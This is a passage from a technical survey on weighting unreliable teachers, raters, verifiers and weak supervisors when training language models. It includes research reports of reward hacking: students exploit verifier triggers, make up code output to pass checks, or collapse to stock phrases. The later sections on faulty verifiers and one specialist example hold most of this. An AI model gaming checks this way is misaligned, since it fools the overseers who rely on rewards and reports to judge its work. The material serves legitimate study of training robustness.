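The gate accepts a teacher with a true pass rate of 0.3 more than a fifth of the time, and rejects one with a pass rate of 0.7 equally often. It is much more accurate when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. These errors matter less if training returns to the same prompt, because the teacher makes three new attempts each time. Over many visits, the gate has the same average effect as a weight of 3p² − 2p³, where p is the true pass rate.

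The researchers varied the threshold from one in five to five in five, using the smaller student and mathematics problems. Three in five, a simple majority, was best on all three benchmarks, with gains of 1.9 to 3.7 points over ungated training. Looser thresholds still helped on two of the benchmarks, but less. Requiring five in five rejected so much good teaching that accuracy on one benchmark fell to 52.0, below the 54.3 of ungated training. The sweep used the same benchmarks as the main comparison, so it shows how the gate behaves but does not independently confirm the chosen threshold.

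The gate both removes doubtful teaching and adds reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a version that only skips the prompts on which the teacher fails. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training | No gate | Rejected prompts skipped | Reinforcement learning on rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| Mathematics, 35 billion | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
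| All three subjects, 4 billion | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
| All three subjects, 35 billion | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

Skipping helped in every row, but its share of the gain varied widely. With the larger student on mathematics, it accounted for only 0.07 of the 0.67-point gain, and the rest came from the added reinforcement learning. When one student learned all three subjects, skipping alone provided most of the gain at the larger size and beat the full method at the smaller one.

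The extra attempts add little training time because, in on-policy distillation, the teacher is mostly idle while the student writes. In one run, the attempts raised the average use of the teacher's processors from 9.8% to 78.9%. In a matched comparison on code, each training step took 5.9% longer.

### A teacher that is better than nothing

TGOPD evaluates the teacher against a fixed standard, regardless of how good the student is. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time may still substantially improve a student that solves it 2% of the time.

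The I-SDPO method of Zhang and colleagues instead uses the teacher on a prompt only if all 16 of the student's attempts fail. A student that succeeds with probability p on each attempt therefore gets the teacher's help with probability (1 − p)^16, which is 18.5% when p is 0.1 and 2.8% when p is 0.2. Average accuracy on science questions was 56.7% with reinforcement learning alone, 65.7% with the teacher used on every prompt, and 70.3% with this rule. Replacing each wrong answer with the teacher's guidance, even when another of the student's answers to the same prompt was right, gave 66.0%.

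The two methods can treat the hardest problems in opposite ways. If neither model can solve a problem, TGOPD rejects the teacher and uses reinforcement learning, which then has no signal to learn from. Among the mathematics prompts where TGOPD rejected the teacher, all four of the student's answers were wrong in 19.3% of groups with the smaller student and 10.1% with the larger. I-SDPO would use the teacher in these cases. This is reasonable because its teacher has the correct solution in its prompt, so the problem's difficulty is weaker evidence about the quality of its targets. TGOPD's teacher doesn't see the solution, so its failures are much stronger evidence that it is unreliable.

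Neither rule accounts for how the teacher's reliability varies within an answer. A teacher may solve a problem every time it starts from scratch but still give bad targets in the middle of a student's confused attempt.

### Checking a single token

In some tasks, a program can check individual tokens. In *Trust the Right Teacher*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find a button or other element on a screenshot and write its coordinates. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, but its screenshot has a green rectangle around the right element. Suppose the element spans the horizontal positions from 412 to 438, and the student has written "4". If the teacher's most probable next digit is "2", it passes the check, because 420 to 429 are all inside the element. A "7" fails, because 470 to 479 are all outside it. But if the student began with "5", every next digit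 fails. The teacher can thus become unreliable from one token to the next, even though it still has the rectangle showing exactly where the element is.

Huang and colleagues assign a weight of 3p to a digit that passes, where p is the teacher's probability for that digit. They assign 1.5p to a digit that fails and 1 to every other token. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Weights on coordinate digits | Accuracy |
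|---|---|
| All 1 | 70.43 |
| 1 if the digit passes, 0.5 if it fails | 69.97 |
| 3p, without the check | 70.19 |
| 3 if the digit passes, 1.5 if it fails | 71.12 |
| 3p if the digit passes, 0 if it fails | 71.46 |
| 3p if the digit passes, 1.5p if it fails | 72.23 |

Neither the check nor the teacher's probability helped alone, but together they added 1.8 points. This may be partly because the check alone reduces the total weight on coordinate digits, the tokens that matter most in this task, and the factor of 3 restores it. The experiments don't include a fixed weight of 3 on every digit, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from emphasising coordinates and how much from knowing which digits to trust. With a different, smaller model, the full method gained 0.7 points.

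Discarding the digits that failed the check was worse than halving their weight. The check tests only the teacher's most probable digit, and the teacher's distribution may still contain useful information about the other possible digits.

The teacher's confidence was moderately informative here. In a sample of 565 digits, its average probability was 0.71 for digits that passed and 0.30 for those that failed, a correlation of 0.30. There is a plausible reason why confidence was more informative here than on TGOPD's code prompts. When the student has already written a wrong digit, a teacher that can see the target has no good way to continue and may well spread its probability over several digits. When a teacher is wrong about a program, nothing comparable signals the error.

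### Dividing attention among specialists

With several teachers, the question becomes which one to trust. The usual approach sends each prompt to the teacher that specializes in its subject. This requires subject labels, and it uses the same teacher for the whole answer, even though one paragraph may need algebra and the next careful formatting.

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrustMOPD, which divides the weight among specialists at every token, without labels. The method relies on all the specialists having started as the same *reference model* before each went through reinforcement learning in one subject. Where a specialist's next-token probabilities differ greatly from the reference model's, its training has probably taught it something relevant.

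At each point in the student's answer, the method computes log[q_k(v)/q_ref(v)] for every token v in the vocabulary, where q_k is specialist k's distribution and q_ref is the reference model's. It subtracts the average of these values from each one, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the specialist's *displacement*, ρ_k.

Raw displacements are misleading because some specialists have moved further than others everywhere. On mathematics prompts, the code specialist's average was 6.33 and the mathematics specialist's only 4.08. Sun and colleagues therefore divide each displacement by that specialist's own average, μ_k, on a fixed sample of the initial student's answers. The weights are

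w_k = (ρ_k/μ_k)^7 / Σ_j (ρ_j/μ_j)^7.

The power of 7 exaggerates differences. If the adjusted displacements are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9, the weights are 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06.

In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter student learned from specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions. Each prompt in one training set needed a single skill, while most prompts in the other combined two. The table gives the average score over the three subjects, from five training runs per method. The student's average was 24.89 before training, and using the right specialist directly for each subject gave an average of 30.52.

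| Weights on the three specialists | Single-skill prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.95 | 27.65 |
| Random at each token | 27.72 | 27.96 |
| One specialist per prompt, chosen by subject label | 30.18 | – |
| By displacement | 30.04 | 30.41 |

The random weights, used as a control, sum to one and often favour one specialist heavily, as the method's weights do, but they did no better than equal weights. The gain must therefore come from giving weight to the right specialist rather than from uneven weighting itself. On single-skill prompts, the method came within 0.14 points of the version that knew the subject. The specialist for the prompt's subject got the largest average weight in at least 91% of answers in each subject.

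Sun and colleagues also replaced displacement with three other signals: the teacher's likelihood, its entropy, and its divergence from the student. These scored 1.5 to 3.1 points lower, about the same as equal weights. Removing the adjustment for each specialist's average lowered scores by 0.3 points on single-skill prompts and 1.3 on mixed ones. Using the same weights throughout an answer made almost no difference on single-skill prompts but lowered scores by 0.9 points on mixed ones, so varying the weights by token helped mainly when the required skill varied too. With specialists from another model family, the method beat equal weights by 1.4 and 1.2 points.

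These results are firmer than those for position weights, because the differences are several times the variation between training runs. But displacement measures something closer to relevance than to reliability. Sun and colleagues prove that if a specialist's training reached an ideal optimum, its displacement would be proportional to how strongly its expected reward varies with the choice of next token. Displacement is therefore large where the choice affected the specialist's reward in training, whether or not the specialist learned the right choice. For example, a code specialist that had learned to exploit faulty tests would have moved far from the reference at the tokens where it exploits them.

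### When every teacher is wrong

The weights in TrustMOPD always sum to one. If all three displacements fell to a tenth of their size, the weights would still be 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06. The method can shift weight from one specialist to another but can't reduce the total, so when every specialist is wrong on a prompt, the student still trains on their targets with the same total weight.

Confident teachers also get more influence than their weights suggest. With reverse KL, the weighted loss is lowest when the student matches the geometric mean of the teachers' distributions, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For example, two equally weighted teachers might score the same two tokens, one giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.01 and 0.99. An ordinary average would be 0.46 and 0.54, but the student learns 0.23 and 0.77, which is much closer to the more confident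 teacher, so a weight of one half doesn't halve the error if that teacher is wrong.

In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) estimate each teacher's pass rate on each prompt from 16 verified attempts. They use only teachers whose pass rate is above a threshold, with weights proportional to exp(s/0.25), where s is the pass rate. Two accepted teachers with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.77 and 0.23. If no teacher qualifies, they leave the prompt out of distillation.

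Their teachers are also meant to have different strengths, so each new one starts from the same model but trains only on prompts that the earlier ones haven't solved reliably. The resulting student beat its best single teacher by 2.0% on mathematics, 8.3% on code and 6.9% on following instructions, in relative terms. These gains reflect the choice of teachers and an additional loss as well as the weighting.

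The two approaches can be combined. A trainer with a verifier could drop the specialists that fail a prompt, then use displacement to divide each token's weight among the rest.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it measures | What it requires | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy (Zhang and colleagues) | How widely the teacher spreads its probability | Nothing extra | The teacher is confidently wrong, or several continuations are good |
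| Position in the answer (Liu and colleagues) | How far the student has got | A test to find the trend | The student has already gone wrong, or answers are cut short |
| Pass rate on the prompt (*Verify Before You Distill*; Lu and colleagues) | Whether the teacher can solve the problem itself | A verifier and 3 to 16 attempts per teacher | The teacher can solve the problem but not continue the student's attempt |
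| Check on each token (Huang and colleagues) | Whether the teacher's top choice can still lead to a right answer | Known answers and a task with checkable tokens | The teacher's favourite is wrong but the rest of its distribution is useful |
| Displacement from a reference (Sun and colleagues) | How much specialist training changed the teacher's preferences | A shared ancestor for all teachers | Training taught the wrong thing, or every specialist is wrong |

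Entropy, position and displacement can be used without checking whether answers are correct during training, so they suit open-ended tasks such as writing. However, their link to reliability has been observed only in particular models and may not hold for others. Pass rates and token checks measure correctness more directly, but they work only on tasks where a program can check the answer, and any errors in that program cause errors in the weights.

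## Learning from fallible preferences, imperfect verifiers and weaker supervisors

Language models also learn from judgements of whole answers. A rater may pick the better of two answers, a verifier may mark an answer right or wrong, or a weaker model may label examples for a stronger one. The same model of the teacher applies to all three cases, but the same error can have little effect in one and ruin training in another.

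### From a rater's choice to a loss

Suppose a rater reads two answers to a prompt, A and B, and picks A. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the student on that choice. It compares the student with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference, and computes a margin

d = β [log(p_θ(A)/p_ref(A)) − log(p_θ(B)/p_ref(B))],

where β is a setting. The margin is positive when training has raised A's probability by a larger factor than B's. DPO assumes that a rater picks A with probability σ(d), where σ is the sigmoid curve, so the loss on this choice is −log σ(d). This is ordinary cross-entropy with two classes, and the rater's choice is the label.

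Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, but each rater records the wrong choice with probability ε = 0.2. The share of recorded choices for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A student that fits this share has a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.2, so the errors roughly halve how far training moves it. Training still moves the student toward A, as it would with any error rate below one half.

Raters who favour whichever answer they see first make more errors in one direction than the other. Unequal error rates can change the student's decisions in classification, but they are less of a problem in preference learning. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that unequal error rates have the same effect as equal ones if swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the student's score, as it does for d.

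### Conservative, unbiased and weighted losses

Write ℓ(d) for −log σ(d), the loss if A is better, and ℓ(−d) for the loss if B is better. In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed a *conservative* version of DPO, which treats each choice as slightly uncertain:

(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d).

Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, pointed out that both this loss and the original are biased when raters slip. Their replacement is the two-class unbiased loss with equal noise rates:

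[(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The reliability-weighted version follows from the mixture model, in which random slips at rate ε correspond to π = 1 − 2ε and u = 1/2. By the gradient identity, its gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient times

w = πσ(d) / [πσ(d) + (1 − π)/2].

The table compares the four losses with ε = 0.2. The second column shows what the student learns from many raters, 90% of whom really prefer A. The remaining columns show how strongly one choice pushes the margin in its favour, depending on the probability the student gives that choice.

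| Loss | Learned probability of A | Push at 0.9 | Push at 0.5 | Push at 0.1 | Push at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Conservative | 0.64 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Unbiased | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Reliability-weighted | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The conservative loss adds more noise to choices that are already noisy, which moves the student further from 0.90. It does prevent near-certainty about any single comparison, because it pushes the student's probability back down once it exceeds 0.8. The unbiased and weighted losses both recover the true 0.90, but a surprising choice has the largest effect on the student under the unbiased loss and almost none under the weighted loss. The unbiased loss relies on many other raters to cancel the error, and a dataset with only one choice per pair has no other raters of that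 pair.

### Reliability for each comparison or each rater

Recent methods replace the single flip rate with an estimate for each comparison. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own number r between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed choice as

rσ(d) + (1 − r)σ(−d).

At r = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At r = 1/2 the rater's choice has no effect, and at r = 0 the student learns the reverse of that choice. The mixture's π corresponds to 2r − 1, so this model also covers negative reliabilities, which an ordinary mixture can't represent. An unconstrained r would let the method treat any choice as an error, so a penalty holds r at exactly 1 unless the student clearly contradicts the rater. The student first trains with ordinary DPO, then the method alternates between updating the r values and updating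 the student.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of them at random. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a separate judge model preferred the trained student to one trained by DPO on the unreversed data, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
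| Conservative, true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Unbiased, true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Luo and colleagues | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The conservative loss did worse than no correction, as expected from a loss that adds noise to already noisy labels. PLC-DPO, a competing method, uses the student's margin to classify each comparison as clean, flipped or tied. PLC-DPO and the new method both maintained their scores as the flip rate rose.

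It isn't clear that the two methods beat ordinary DPO by finding the flipped choices. At each flip rate, the share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped comparisons was no higher than chance, yet it scored as well as Luo and colleagues' more selective method, which reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped comparisons and 11–13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO without added flips, perhaps because the original data contains errors or because limiting the influence of surprising comparisons helps for some other reason.

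Luo and colleagues prove that someone who considers flipped and unflipped equally likely beforehand cannot always tell from a single choice whether it was flipped, even if they know the true preference probabilities. Their error rate is 10% if 90% of raters prefer A, and 40% if 60% do. Flips are therefore nearly undetectable when raters are almost evenly split, though these flips also do the least harm.

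Other methods estimate reliability for each comparison or each rater. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the features of the comparison. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to raters and weights comparisons using the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes another common approach, which gives each rater a parameter for how consistently they choose the better answer. All per-rater methods require a record of who made each choice, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets don't reliably include this.

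### Error and disagreement

These methods assume that raters who disagree are making errors about one correct answer. That assumption is much safer for labels on photographs of animals than for preferences, because raters can also disagree when they want different things. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains that standard training treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference.

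Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and nobody makes mistakes. A student that assumes no errors learns a probability of 0.70 for the short answer. One that assumes a 20% flip rate learns 0.83, because it treats some of the minority's choices as errors. At an assumed 30%, it treats all of them as errors and learns 1. Estimating reliability for each rater can be worse. If the comparisons all concern length, the raters who prefer detail look like people who consistently report the opposite of the truth, and a transition matrix turns each of their votes into evidence for short answers.

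Even without any weighting, a scoring model trained on everyone's pooled choices fits an average rater who may match no actual person, as *PEBS* (2026) points out. The paper cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which leading models reach at most 75.9%. *PEBS* instead estimates calibration settings for each rater and pulls them towards the group's average, which limits the error when there is little data on a rater.

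Asking the same rater twice helps to separate slips from stable views. Someone with a clear preference who slips independently 20% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of repeated comparisons, while a rater who steadily holds a minority view almost never will. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses raters' inconsistency to test whether a stated preference is valid, and finds that the inconsistency varies between domains. But consistency doesn't prove that a choice is right, since a rater may always prefer the more confident of two answers, even when it is false. A sample of trusted labels can expose that habit on factual questions. For questions of taste or values there may be no correct label, so giving a rater a low weight means deciding whose preferences count.

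### When verifier errors only slow learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the student writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the ones that pass a verifier more likely. Let R be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers at a constant rate a and rejects right ones at a constant rate b. A right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so

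E[observed reward | R] = a + (1 − a − b)R.

The training gradient is the average of the reward times ∇ log p_θ(answer). The constant a contributes nothing because the student's probabilities sum to 1, which makes ∇ log p_θ average to zero. The expected gradient is the true gradient multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, so it keeps its direction as long as a + b is below 1. Since a and b are the noise rates ε₋ and ε₊, J is also the reliability π of the equivalent mixture.

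Random verifier errors do less harm when the student is trained to maximize expected reward than random label errors do in classification. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student reproduces the frequencies of the labels, including the wrong ones, whereas expected reward is highest when the student always gives an answer with the highest average reward. Right answers still have the highest average reward as long as J, which is 1 minus the sum of the verifier's two error rates, is positive. The errors do weaken the signal, so it takes more samples to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so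 its J was about 0.50.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a common algorithm that takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. In their model, the student approaches perfect accuracy if J is positive, with noise affecting only how fast it learns. The student drifts if J is zero and gets steadily worse if J is negative. In their experiments on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

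The division makes noise more harmful on hard problems. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J = 0.7. If the student is right half the time, the gap between the average signals for right and wrong answers is 70% of what a perfect verifier would give. If the student is right 10% of the time, the gap falls to 56%, because false positives increase the spread of rewards in a group that would otherwise contain mostly zeros.

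El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Training often includes a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the student's starting point, to stop the student from changing too much. They prove that with this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, however long it runs. In the simpler case without division by the standard deviation, the best student multiplies its original odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). If it starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.5, it ends at 65% with a perfect verifier (J = 1) and at 40% when J is 0.5.

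The correction estimates the error rates and rescales the signal. With real scoring models, it improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In the simple case, dividing the reward by J is the same as multiplying β by J, so a trainer who tunes β carefully might get much of that benefit without estimating error rates.

When training is limited, marking errors can also cause a lasting loss of accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the "rate, not fate" prediction by adding errors to the marks on school mathematics problems and varying the number of answers per problem. The loss persisted even with much more computation.

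Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses on short Python problems. They sometimes reversed the test results for every answer in a group. Late in training, the student scored within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with a perfect verifier at reversal rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty was larger than one point, so these results don't establish a safe reversal rate.

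Reversing all the marks in a group is also a mild form of noise. It exactly reverses the group's training signal, so at rate p the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one. Reversing the marks of single answers at a rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups at that rate lowered it to 0.891, though some of these comparisons rest on two runs. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributes to this difference. If all eight answers in a group are right, there is no training signal, whether the marks are all correct or all reversed. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, that answer gets a signal of −2.6, and training pushes the student away from a right answer.

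### Errors the student can exploit

The formula for J fails when the verifier's errors depend on the answer. With error rates a(y) and b(y) for answer y, the expected reward is

a(y) + [1 − a(y) − b(y)] R(y).

The first term is no longer constant, so it now contributes to the gradient. The student can increase its reward by moving towards answers with a high a(y), whether or not they are right.

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, which at first appears in 1% of both right and wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 1%, so J is 0.99, which predicts almost normal training. But if the student is right 20% of the time, answers with the word get a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2. Training makes the word more common until every answer contains it. The verifier then accepts everything, so the reward no longer distinguishes right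 answers from wrong ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on sums of decimal numbers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the student put it at the start of otherwise sensible working and stopped improving early. When it was "python", the student wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to whether answers containing the trigger were better or worse than average before training. A trigger found in worse answers was harmless if it was rare at first, because the student tended to abandon it before it could spread.

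A verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number, on either side. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made strictly fewer errors, but it led to worse results because it biased the student's answers in one direction.

Wrong rejections were much less dangerous. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one student learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

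Real verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning. By the end of the run, 94% of the student's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

An answer key can also be wrong, which helps explain why studies of noisy rewards disagree. In one of Gupta and Joshi's experiments, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead used an answer key made of the model's own wrong answers. An earlier study had found that students learned surprisingly well from such a key, but Zhu and Kang showed that at least 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were actually right. After they removed these, training on the key lowered accuracy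 on MATH-500 by 9 points compared with training on a correct key.

When the answer key contains the student's most likely mistake, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts that mistake. The student earned 149% more reward than with the correct key, because it only had to repeat its usual mistakes. With half the answers wrong, forward correction didn't consistently help, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rate, because an average rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong answers. They found similar damage from natural errors. Of 600 database questions written by people, 372 had mistakes, and correcting them raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

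In such cases, a and b are not enough for reliability weighting. It needs the probability that the verdict is right for this question and this kind of answer, and that probability has to be updated as the student finds new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose developers retrained it on known triggers. The retraining prevented all eight collapses seen in earlier runs, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the judge 9% to 31% of the time.

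Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it every ten steps was enough to overcome most plateaus, but the collapses stopped only when they used it every second step. The student usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Even a poor verifier can be useful when its verdicts serve as weights. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used the student's most common answer as the answer key, with a verifier helping to choose it. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were right. Weighting the votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the verdicts as a gate made results worse.

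### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

A rater or verifier may eventually know less than the model it judges. To study this in advance, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
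3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct labels for the same examples, as a ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did no harm. For example, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tell whether answers to science questions were right. One small supervisor was 71.7% accurate, the student trained on its labels 80.8%, and the ceiling 89.8%. The student recovered 0.50 of the gap.

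Burns and colleagues also introduced an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which Cui and colleagues write as

(1 − γ) CE(supervisor's label) + γ CE(student's own top class),

where CE is the student's cross-entropy on that target and γ rises from zero during training. It is the "hard" bootstrapping described earlier, with a weight that changes over time but is the same for every example. It improved results on most of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, and in the science example it raised the recovered gap from 0.50 to 0.61.

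Cui and colleagues then used five supervisors. In their Bayesian version, the student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. This lets the student express both which class is likely and how much evidence there is. The table gives the average gap recovered over three runs.

| Supervision | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
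|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor in each column | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Five supervisors, losses averaged | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Five supervisors, accuracy estimated from agreement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The Bayesian version helped only in combination with the confidence loss. This may be because, for a single label, the Dirichlet term equals ordinary cross-entropy on the average class probabilities, so it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The loss function accounts for that strength through an extra penalty on misleading predictions. The method also uses supervisor weights fixed in advance rather than estimating how reliable each supervisor is.

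The gain over simple averaging is also smaller than it looks, at 86.6% accuracy against 85.3%. On a second task, text generation, the Bayesian version scored 0.721 and averaging scored 0.694 when both used the confidence loss. But averaging scored 0.716 without that loss, and the remaining difference is well within the variation between runs.

The supervisors used by Cui and colleagues share many mistakes. Pairs of them agree on about 75% of the test questions, but would agree on only about 59% if their accuracies were the same and their errors were independent. Cui and colleagues consider the supervisors complementary because they treat 75% as low agreement.

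Two other methods select or weight the supervisor's labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) adds reliability estimates to the second step of the experiment. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful of a weak supervisor's noisy labels to train a model that checks individual steps of biological reasoning.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier theoretical guarantee that a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. In the original version, which uses squared error, if the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The guarantee requires a student that can represent the truth but can't reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. If the student copies every label,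 the disagreement is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. Yao and colleagues therefore warn against training too long on weak labels. They also find that the supervisor's confidence should match its accuracy.

A supervisor that makes random mistakes may be a better teacher than a more accurate one whose mistakes are easy to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student learns from them.

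### When to discount the supervisor

A student that is more accurate than its supervisor has good reason to discount the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student is 90% accurate and the supervisor 70%, with two classes and independent errors. When they disagree, the student is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79%. But a confidently wrong student would discount the labels in the same way. If the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of 0.02, the mixture weight is 0.026, whether the student or the supervisor is right.

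In Luo and colleagues' model, reversing all the student's preferences and replacing every r with 1 − r leaves the fit to the data unchanged. More labels of the same kind therefore can't distinguish a sensible student with mostly honest raters from a student with everything backwards and raters who nearly always say the opposite of what they prefer. Luo and colleagues start from the ordinary DPO solution so that their method settles on the version with mostly honest raters. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the related point that if the original model and the weak labels are both biased, no mixture of them will generally lead to the truth, however much data there is.

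The ways of discounting differ in how much correction they allow. With the mixture loss, a confidently wrong student learns slowly from contrary labels, but enough of them will change its answer. The confidence loss can block correction. Suppose the student puts a group of similar inputs in class A, while the supervisor labels a share s of them B. As long as A remains the student's top class, the loss is lowest when the student gives B a probability of (1 − γ)s. The student changes its answer only if this exceeds one half, so if s is 0.9, γ must be below 0.44. Once γ reaches 0.5, even unanimous B labels can't change the answer. Starting γ at zero gives the supervisor a chance to correct such errors early in training.

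Checking the disagreements against a trusted source would help, but an overall average can hide the cases that matter. For example, suppose the student is right on 90% of 950 inputs and the supervisor on 70%, as before, but on another 50 inputs of an unusual type the student is right only 20% of the time and the supervisor 90%. They disagree on about 360 of the 1,000 inputs, and the student is right in 72% of those disagreements, which seems to justify discounting the supervisor everywhere. But about 37 of the disagreements involve the unusual type, and the supervisor is right in 36 of them. A random check of 100 disagreements would include about ten of this type, enough to reveal the problem only if the checker looks at them separately.

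## Testing whether the weights help

A weighted student may beat an unweighted one because the weights identified unreliable targets, but also because they changed the size of the training steps or shifted emphasis between classes, or because the weighted run had a lucky random seed. The student's average score can also rise while it gets worse on the inputs with the lowest weights. The checks that need the least compute are those on the weights themselves, before any student is trained.

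### Auditing the weights

Weights are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so that among targets with a weight of 0.8, about 80% are reliable. Testing this requires a trusted sample that was not used to set the weights. The auditor sorts the sample into bands of similar weight and compares each band's average weight with the share of its targets that were reliable.

If 80% of 200 audited targets are reliable, the 95% interval extends about 5.5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200)). Dividing the 200 targets evenly among five bands leaves 40 in each and widens the interval to about 12 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way takes roughly 1,500 targets per band. A small audit can therefore detect that a weight of 0.8 should be 0.5, but not that it should be 0.77.

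An expert who audits the labels checks whether they are correct, and more labels are correct than reliable. In the example with four animals, about 89% of the labels with a weight of 0.8 should be correct, so an auditor who expected 80% would wrongly conclude that the weights were too low.

As with the teacher's margin, a band's average can hide a group with unreliable labels, so each group needs its own check. If 20 of the 200 audited labels are on dark photographs and only 35% of those 20 are reliable, the interval runs from about 14% to 56%, which is wide but still excludes 80%.

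Without a trusted sample, agreement between annotators gives a rougher check. Two annotators are enough if, as Bucarelli and colleagues assume, all annotators have the same error rates and err independently. With two classes and a flip rate of e, two annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 82% of the time, e is 0.1 and π is 1 − 2e, or 0.8. Exact weights average to π, so an average far from 0.8 suggests that the weights are wrong. An average near 0.8 is weaker evidence that they are right, because individual weights could still be wrong or the annotators could share mistakes.

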